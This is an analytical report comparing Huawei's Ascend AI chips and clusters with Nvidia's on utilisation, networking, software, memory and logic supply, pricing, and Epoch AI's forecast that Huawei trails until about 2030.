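Nvidia's chips don't always run that efficiently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for pre-training on B300s, or 18% on average once slow restarts are included. At 18%, a B300 would do only about 3.6 times as much useful work as Cunningham's 950DT, and Liang's ratio would hold even for training. But an Ascend cluster can also do worse than Cunningham assumes. If it started at the 12% the Shenzhen engineers first got from their 910Cs, the ratio would return to about nine to one. These figures come from different models and software,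 so they only show how much the answer can vary.

Liang used the same four-to-one ratio for training when he equated 50,000 GB300s with 200,000 Ascend 950s. If the ratio is instead eight or ten to one, a lab would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend 950s to match those GB300s.

Cunningham's most surprising result is that a 950DT should use about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, and roughly a third as much as a 910C. Like the speed ratios, this is a calculation. Cunningham left the full method to a companion article, and the training estimate assumes 30% utilisation, which is Huawei's own figure for a tuned run. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues wrote that they had performance numbers for V4 on Huawei chips and planned a direct comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200.

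### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Huawei's SuperPoDs and Nvidia's racks both have a very fast network within a group of chips and a slower one between groups.

Nvidia's group is a single rack of 72 chips, the NVL72. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others and receive as much at the same time. The network is non-blocking, which means every chip can send at full speed at once, whichever chips they are sending to. Data leaving the rack travels at only 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside.

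CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes its basic unit, a server with eight Ascends, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Those switches connect the chips inside the server, and a second layer of switches connects the 48 servers. Huawei uses copper cables within racks and optical links between them. Each chip gets about 400 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, less than half of what Nvidia provides, but Epoch AI classes this network as non-blocking too.

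On paper, a CloudMatrix has about 1.6 times the 16-bit arithmetic of a rack of 72 B300-class chips and more than twice the memory and memory bandwidth, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI start-up, reported that it outperformed Nvidia's H800 at running DeepSeek's R1, though with about four times the energy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. The H800 belongs to the H100's generation, so the result is little evidence of how CloudMatrix compares with Blackwell.

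Even a non-blocking network can be uneven. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *StrataCL*, a paper with several Huawei co-authors, measured transfers inside a CloudMatrix:

| Transfer | Speed (gigabytes a second) | Delay (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two dies of one chip | 210 | 0.2 |
| Between chips in one server | 170 | 0.7 |
| Between servers | 150 | 2.1 |

A task that divides its data evenly may therefore have to wait for the most distant transfers.

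Part of the lost time comes from software. Huawei's standard communication library copies data into a separate area of memory before sending it, and copies it again on arrival. When Hu and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on 512 dies, communication slowed the calculations running alongside it by 25%. A version of the library that skips the copies cut the slowdown to 13%. Their own library, StrataCL, also divides near and distant transfers more evenly among the parts of each chip. It made inference 1.9 times as fast in one production workload and training steps 1.4 times as fast in another.

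Communication also takes up parts of the 910C that could otherwise be used for calculation. Hu and colleagues needed 24 of the 48 vector cores on each die to reach 95% of the network's peak speed. The 950 has a separate engine for communication, which should leave more of the chip free to run the model.

### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

Huawei plans a much larger group with the 950. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD can hold 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, 32 of which contain only communication equipment. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Huawei exhibited a machine with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum.

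A non-blocking network is impractical at the SuperPoD's full size. If half the chips in Nvidia's rack send data to the other half, the network must carry 36 × 0.9, or about 32 terabytes a second. Half of the SuperPoD is 4,096 chips, and each can send about 1 terabyte a second, so its network would have to carry about 4,100 terabytes a second, more than 120 times as much. That would take a huge number of switches and optical parts, which use power and sometimes fail.

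Huawei builds the network in layers. It connects 64 chips within a rack, 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods into the complete system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. The advertised speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and Huawei doesn't guarantee that rate between distant chips. Huawei also hasn't published how fast data can move between the two halves of the system, so outsiders can't tell how severe the congestion would be.

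The design suits jobs that developers can arrange to keep most data nearby. Serving a mixture-of-experts model is a good candidate. If the operator spreads the experts over more chips, each chip stores fewer of them and has more memory left for users' conversations. The chips exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so the delay of each message matters more than bandwidth. SemiAnalysis's benchmarks support the general idea. Nvidia's 72-chip racks did better on V4 than similar chips in groups of eight, because the experts could spread further without leaving the fast network.

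Ascend clusters are poorly suited to jobs in which distant chips must repeatedly exchange large blocks of data. Pre-training can be one of these jobs, unless the software keeps most of the traffic within racks or pods.

More chips also mean more breakdowns. 陶 notes that Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model on a cluster of 16,000 chips was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. If a lab replaced each of those chips with four Ascends that failed at the same rate, it would face an interruption about every 46 minutes.

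### CANN and CUDA

A chip's real speed can vary several-fold depending on the software. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same kind of GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. The chip maker's software carries out each operation with a kernel, a small program written for that chip. Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN both provide kernels, a compiler and tools for communication between chips, but CUDA's users have had much longer to find errors and write faster kernels.

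Ascend trails Nvidia most when a model uses unusual operations. On Nvidia's chips, a compiler can create missing kernels as the program runs and combine several operations into one, so intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) found no equivalent in the inference software for Ascend. Operations that Huawei's library didn't cover ran one at a time, which is slower.

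Developers can write the missing kernels themselves, but the easier tools for doing so are weak. Many use Triton, a language that hides most details of the chip. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that kernels from the Ascend version of Triton are far slower than those in Huawei's own library, partly because that version takes no account of how the chip's memory is organised. Careful tuning can recover some of the speed. In *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark of kernel tuning on the 910C, the best speedups ranged from 1.17 to 3.29 times, depending on the kernel.

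Yu's study describes the practical difficulties in the most detail. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, one for text and one that could also read images, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. They worked properly only after 12 corrections to Huawei's inference plug-in. One error corrupted answers without causing a crash, and others appeared only after an apparently normal start. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed because they gave wrong results or made the system unstable.

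Under sustained load, kernel faults occasionally stopped the service, so Yu added a program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six, the queue filled up and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Decode is efficient only with many users at once, so this low limit makes it inefficient.

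Yu tested one server and one generation of the software, on models chosen partly because they were difficult, and did not run the same test on Nvidia chips. Huawei may have fixed many of the errors since.

The launch of V4 shows CANN at its best. Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN supported the model well on release day, whereas a year earlier only CUDA had been ready for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. V4-Pro at first produced just one or two tokens a second per user on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Nvidia had trouble too, as one of its inference programs corrupted V4-Pro's output for more than a week.

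These findings are compatible with Yu's. Huawei had early access to V4 and prepared a standard version for its newest chips, while Yu combined features that the plug-in's developers had apparently not tested together. A large lab can get Huawei's help with its flagship model, but a smaller team with an unusual design may have to solve problems like Yu's itself.

Huawei is trying to reduce that work. It has made CANN open source, and by August 2026 the project had more than 3,500 active developers a month, according to 陶. The 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming, in which many small threads each follow their own path through the data. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which is efficient for regular calculations but makes it harder to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips.

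## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Huawei probably can't make enough Ascend chips to replace the Nvidia computing power that Chinese companies could lose abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equal to about 880,000 H100s. Kok and colleagues report that, before the November rule, the think tank IFP projected that the computing power available to Chinese companies through overseas data centres would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is about twice Huawei's 2026 output, and demand for Huawei's chips already exceeded supply.

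Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will ship 5.9 million in 2026. Most of the 2026 chips are from the latest Blackwell generation or its successor, Rubin, so they amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure is only 6%.

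### Output in 2026 by chip and memory source

Epoch AI based most of its estimate on how much memory Huawei could get for each type of chip. It converted the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their speeds with the H100's, using 8-bit speeds for the 950 series (1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51) and 16-bit speeds for the 910C (about 750 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.76), which doesn't support 8-bit floating-point numbers.

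| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 326,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 870,000 |

The total is slightly below 880,000, probably because Epoch AI uses a somewhat higher speed for the 910C. That older chip makes up 29% of the units but 38% of the computing power, and it depends on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer legally buy.

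The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans, not from an estimate of memory supply. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The agreement is reassuring, but it is partly because both figures draw on reports of Huawei's plans.

It is also unclear how easy the 950PR's memory is to make. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei markets it as its own HBM, called HiBL 1.0, which it developed with CXMT. If the memory is closer to LPDDR, as Epoch AI thinks, the HBM shortage doesn't limit production of the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output.

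Chips in the same row of the table vary in quality. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) identifies many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only some of the logic dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory and sells them as lesser versions. The H100-equivalent total may be too high because it assumes that every chip runs at full speed.

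### The stockpile of foreign memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US controls of December 2024 took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, according to SemiAnalysis, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline for full compliance.

Epoch AI's assumptions make it possible to work out how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. A 910B uses four and a 910C uses eight, and one package in five fails during assembly:

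Stacks in finished chips: (300,000 × 4) + (610,000 × 8) ≈ 6.1 million

Stacks used, including failures: 6.1 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7.6 million

Stacks left: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million

Further 910Cs: 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

Epoch AI adds 150,000 more because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in some of its 2025 chips and saved that much of the stockpile.

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stacks. If Huawei got 70% instead of 80%, the remaining stacks would be enough for only 150,000 chips. If it got 90%, they would be enough for 410,000. In either case, Huawei would use up the stockpile in 2026, according to Epoch AI's model. SemiAnalysis had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C was sold out there by late August 2026, but the cause could be strong demand rather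 than a lack of memory.

Huawei can't use the leftover stacks in the 950DT. They hold 16 gigabytes each, and the 950DT has room for four stacks of at least 24 gigabytes.

### Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei can legally get HBM only from Chinese makers. CXMT is by far the largest, and Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that wafers take five months to become finished chips, so Ascends finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT's HBM lines were much smaller than those expected by the end of 2026. Accounting for this delay and for the gradual expansion during the year cuts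 the estimate of 2026 memory supply by three quarters, to enough for 240,000 950DTs.

Even this may be too optimistic. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported in January 2026 that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production. CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3, the generation the 950DT needs, in the first half of the year, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not yet placed any orders for mass production. As of 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM under its own name and had not said who made it.

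If Huawei made none of the 240,000 chips, its output for 2026 would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. That percentage would barely change, but Chinese labs would lose three-quarters of the 950DTs, the Ascend version meant for training.

Huawei also has to share China's HBM supply with Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others. As they expand their own chip production, Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. On these assumptions, Chinese HBM would be enough for Ascends with the computing power of about 1 million H100s in 2028, when Nvidia could produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's, up from 0.5% in 2026. Epoch AI's range is wide, but Nvidia would still produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei throughout it.

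Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, with its share rising from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

The 1% forecast leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. In 2026 the 950PR provides three times as much computing power as the chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei could keep making chips like it if the shortage lasted, although its published plans up to 2029 include no others with such slow memory.

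Epoch AI also divides Nvidia's lead over these HBM-based Ascends into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

So the memory shortage should ease considerably in two years, but most of the benefit disappears because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's.

### Smuggled memory

US rules restrict sales of separate HBM to China, but the restrictions on a finished package depend on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes how smugglers exploit this difference, based on reporting by The Information. One smuggler's company designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers take them across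 the border in luggage and cars. Workshops on the mainland then heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp during removal.

Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. TechRadar noted that the account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and cites no shipment volumes or seizures.

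Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory is similarly uncertain. Epoch AI treated the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part in smuggling as smuggling income, then converted it into memory at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, and the price is one reason. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If the distributors' prices also rose, some of their extra revenue came from higher prices, and they sold less memory than Epoch AI calculated.

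Epoch AI tested whether smuggling could close the gap by assuming that Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers could supply. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. At the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 a unit, it would cost nearly $300 billion, or about $111 a gigabyte, even if each unit held 36 gigabytes.

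Smaller-scale smuggling could still matter to individual labs. At that price, the memory for a four-stack chip like the 950DT would cost about $16,000, which a well-funded lab could afford for a few thousand chips.

### The supply of logic dies

SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that Huawei would have plenty of logic dies, because it had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in violation of US export controls and SMIC was expanding. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. With enough HBM for every die, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

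A rough calculation supports the claim that Huawei needs only a small part of this capacity. A standard wafer fits about 140 of the 950's dies. If a third of them worked, which is about what the defect rate in one of Epoch AI's examples implies, each wafer would provide about 47 working dies. For 1.5 million chips with two dies each, SMIC would need to start about 5,400 wafers a month, less than a tenth of its estimated capacity for 2026. The 910C's larger dies would require more wafers, but not enough to change the conclusion.

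SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give similar figures for 2025, at 805,000 and 800,000 chips respectively. For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds. Epoch AI's total includes just 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, so almost all of the difference comes from chips with other memory. These include chips made with leftover stockpiled HBM or smuggled HBM, and 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, but it has since become more positive about Huawei. In October 2026, after testing a 950PR, Shan and Patel predicted that DeepSeek would probably be running mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

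Huawei's plans from 2025 were for fewer chips than Epoch AI's estimate. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story, reported that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies, so if the estimate is right, Huawei must have expanded its plans considerably.

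There are newer signs that logic could become a constraint too. Kok and colleagues quote a Maybank strategist who said in November that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity. That figure doesn't separate SMIC's advanced lines from its older ones, and SMIC could still give Huawei more wafers by making fewer phone chips. But the November rule has increased competition for the advanced lines. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is steering them towards much older processes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story. Designers that can't use TSMC will probably want SMIC's advanced lines, which Huawei also needs.

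More wafers wouldn't help immediately. Tom's Hardware reported a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers took about eight months to become finished Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If SMIC had started extra wafers on the day the rule took effect, the chips would be ready in about July 2027. Huawei could respond faster if it had spare dies, but it would still need memory for them.

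### Prices and allocation for buyers

Ascend chips were scarce before the United States restricted rentals. In September, Huawei postponed its plans to sell them worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). However, the first 950DT cluster is meant for foreign customers.

China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Sources in the report blamed the increases on the cost of high-bandwidth memory.

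At its new price, the 950DT provides only about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, it would have matched the B300. Chinese labs can't legally buy the B300, though, so Huawei doesn't have to match its value.

No Ascend prices seem to have been published since 19 November, but demand has clearly increased. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may redirect up to half of its Nvidia budget. If it spent 15 billion yuan on 950DT cards at the September price, it could buy about 60,000, nearly a fifth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

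Tencent won't spend all of it that way and may buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it has invested in, although one source expected Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier in 2027. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from T-Head, its own design unit. ByteDance will put more money into its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has settled the amounts, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

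Reuters' sources said Chinese production couldn't keep up with this demand. Three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The companies evidently don't expect to replace all the Nvidia computing power they had planned to use.

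Huawei doesn't publish how it divides its chips among customers. For the three labs, the only reported allocation is DeepSeek's 16,000, and even DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei's expected output of 320,000 950DTs would be enough for six programmes on the scale of Kimi K3 at Cunningham's minimum of 50,000 chips each, but only if Tencent, ByteDance and every other customer received none.

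## What it means to say Huawei trails Nvidia until about 2030

More memory would let Huawei make more chips, but each would still be weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. This is the most detailed forecast behind the claim that Huawei trails Nvidia until about 2030.

The forecast is about Huawei's lag, the time between the launch of an Nvidia chip and the launch of an Ascend that matches it. The lag is easy to confuse with the performance gap, which is how many times faster Nvidia's best chip is than Huawei's on a given date. The gap in total computing power also depends on how many chips each company makes.

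### A constant lag and a widening gap

Nvidia released the B200 in late 2024. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, which Huawei planned for late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200's peak speed. That is a lag of about four years, regardless of how fast Nvidia's newest chip is by then.

For a company that is exactly four years behind, the performance gap equals Nvidia's own improvement over those four years:

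gap = speed of Nvidia's best chip today ÷ speed of its best chip four years ago

A four-year lag means a gap of about 7 times if Nvidia's chips improve by 63% a year, and about 17.5 times if they slightly more than double each year.

Epoch AI's figures show a similar change. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is nearly 7 times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 in 2027, which is the ratio between Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, and the 950 (in trillions of operations a second):

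35,000 ÷ 2,000 = 17.5

The Council on Foreign Relations found a similar trend in TPP. TrendForce reports that the Council put the gap at about five times and expected it to widen to about 17 times by the second half of 2027.

The 17.5 figure now looks too high for most of 2027, because it reflects Huawei's older schedule. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the first version of the Ascend 960, which should do 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Rubin would be 8.75 times as fast. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra might not widen the gap much. Epoch AI's median estimate for that chip is 38,000 trillion operations a second, and the denser Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly slipped to 2028.

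Nvidia leads Huawei by about 25 to one in total computing power in 2026. Epoch AI's research summary *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will remain around four years behind on this measure too.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

Huawei's 2025 roadmap had a single Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027, but there are now two versions. Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said on 17 September 2026 that the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). Huawei plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029, and says computing power will keep doubling.

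Some of the new specifications are better than Huawei had promised. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the 960PR's 4-bit performance was double what had been expected. A week after the announcement, Somala and Bye put Huawei's target at a sevenfold improvement over two generations, compared with fourfold in the 2025 plan. If they are counting from the 950 to the 970, the 970 would do about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, slightly more than the B300.

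The lag then depends on what the buyer needs from the chip:

| Measure | Ascend chip | Nvidia chip it would match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillions of operations a second) | 960DT, early 2027: 2,000 | H100, 2022: 1,979 | More than four years |
| 4-bit arithmetic (trillions of operations a second) | 970, 2028: about 14,000 | B300, 2025: 13,500 | About three years |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 960DT, early 2027: 9.6 | B200, late 2024: 8 | Just over two years |

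*刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) gives the 960DT's arithmetic speed, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives its bandwidth. Huawei is closest to Nvidia in bandwidth, but it has to find enough fast memory to ship the 960DT in quantity. It has reportedly told customers that most of that memory will be South Korean.

Huawei's new date is also for a finished chip, not a large cluster. According to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*, Huawei will sell the air-cooled version of the 960 SuperPoD from the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version from the fourth. The 2025 plan scheduled the SuperPoD for the fourth quarter, so customers who want the full system gain at most a few months. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that some of Huawei's numbers still need a datasheet to confirm them.

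Huawei's faster releases reduce its lag only if its chips improve faster than Nvidia's. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that Huawei had produced its latest SuperPoD upgrade in a year, "far quicker than before" (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). Nvidia has also moved quickly, from the B200 in late 2024 to Rubin in the second half of 2026.

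Huawei could also get more computing power from the chips it has. According to 李, the company says its latest networking raises utilisation from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would provide 1.75 times as much useful computing power from the same chips. 杨 reports a larger gain, 2.75 times, based on a simulation by one of Huawei's own laboratories that compared SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips with ordinary eight-chip servers. Neither gain was measured in a customer's training run.

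### Why SMIC's transistors are less dense

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC can't buy them, so it uses older machines with 193-nanometre light and prints the finest patterns in several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure slows production and adds a chance of error.

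Epoch AI thinks that China probably won't have its own advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030, and that SMIC won't get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade. SMIC's N+3 process, which it uses for the Ascend 950, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million. SMIC will improve, but TSMC plans to start production on its 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre-class one by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one.

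Density explains only part of the performance gap. Rubin has about twice the density of the 950 and roughly twice as much logic area, which together would make it about four times as fast. On paper it is 17.5 times as fast, so another factor of about four must come from elsewhere, such as the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed and the power supply. Huawei would therefore still be far behind Nvidia even if it had TSMC's machines.

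### Larger packages

The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 will probably move to N+4, which is only about 20% denser. Under the 2025 plan, however, the 970 was to be four times as fast as the 950:

4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

Huawei therefore needs a more than threefold improvement without denser transistors. Epoch AI expects most of it to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both.

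Defects make larger dies expensive. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, of which 70% work. With the same density of defects, the share of working dies at 800 square millimetres would be:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12, or 12%

Using several smaller dies avoids this problem but makes assembly harder. If one connection fails, the manufacturer may have to throw away the whole package, including its scarce memory.

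Nvidia can also build bigger packages. TSMC plans to increase the maximum package size from 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times that area in 2028.

It is also unclear how much of the 960's improvement will come from extra silicon. Tom's Hardware doubted that the 960 was simply two 950s joined together, because the original plan barely increased the speed of its links to other chips. Somala and Bye note that the updated design also shifts towards short number formats, which let a chip do more calculations with the same amount of silicon. This shift should help inference most, so the lag in training could remain longer than the lag in 4-bit arithmetic suggests.

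### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan is to divide a logic circuit between two dies and bond one on top of the other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but up to twice as many fit over a given area. Some signals can also take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die along a wire, which saves time and power.

Manufacturers already stack memory dies and connect them with solder bumps. These bumps are too large and too far apart to connect two halves of a logic circuit, which exchange signals constantly. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly and fits many more connections into the same area.

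Huawei is starting with phone chips. It says its folded 2026 Kirin chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and can run at a 13% higher peak clock speed. Buyers can't get the power saving and the higher speed at the same time, because Huawei measured the power saving at a lower clock speed and voltage.

An Ascend is much harder to fold than a phone chip. It uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking makes the heat harder to remove. Defects are also a bigger problem. If only 12% of large dies work, the chance that both dies in a random pair work is about 1.5%, compared with about 50% for the phone chip in Epoch AI's example. A manufacturer can improve these odds by testing the dies before bonding them. US controls don't cover the machines that place tested dies on a wafer, but they do cover some of the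 tools Huawei would need for three or more layers.

Huawei plans for the Ascend 990, due in 2030, to be the first Ascend to use LogicFolding. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation, expected in 2028. Two layers of TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 137 million for an Ascend 970 made on N+4. Nvidia's transistor density would then be nearly four times Huawei's, up from about twice.

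Huawei hopes that stacking layers will give its chips the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC aims to reach that density about two years earlier with a single layer. Epoch AI expects the stacked version to use more power, cost more and have a lower yield.

### 2030 is not a forecast of parity

"Behind until at least 2030" gives the earliest date Huawei might catch up with Nvidia, so it could still be years behind in 2030. If the lag is still four years then, Huawei's best chip will match one that Nvidia sold in 2026. If Huawei then made two years' worth of Nvidia's progress every year, the lag would shrink by one year annually and Huawei would draw level in 2034. If it only matched Nvidia's pace, it would stay four years behind. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up but gives no date.

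Epoch AI roughly estimated Huawei's output in 2030 under optimistic assumptions. It assumed that Chinese companies would begin processing 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, well above another estimate of 1.4 million, and would use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

With that much memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is already higher, at 23 million, so even in this scenario Huawei would be more than four years behind in total output.

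The estimate assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, and that each chip does 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and has 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei hasn't published either specification. A chip that fast would count as about four H100s, so Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million of them. If each had only 288 gigabytes, as Huawei planned for the 970, the same total memory would be enough for 16 to 24 million H100-equivalents, but SMIC would have to supply a third more logic dies.

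### Other forecasts and how they could fail

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that SMIC will not get the most advanced lithography machines and that Huawei and Nvidia will roughly keep to their plans. The forecast would be wrong if an Ascend chip matched Nvidia's Rubin before the second half of 2029, because the lag would then be less than three years. A long delay to the Ascend 970 would make the lag longer than forecast.

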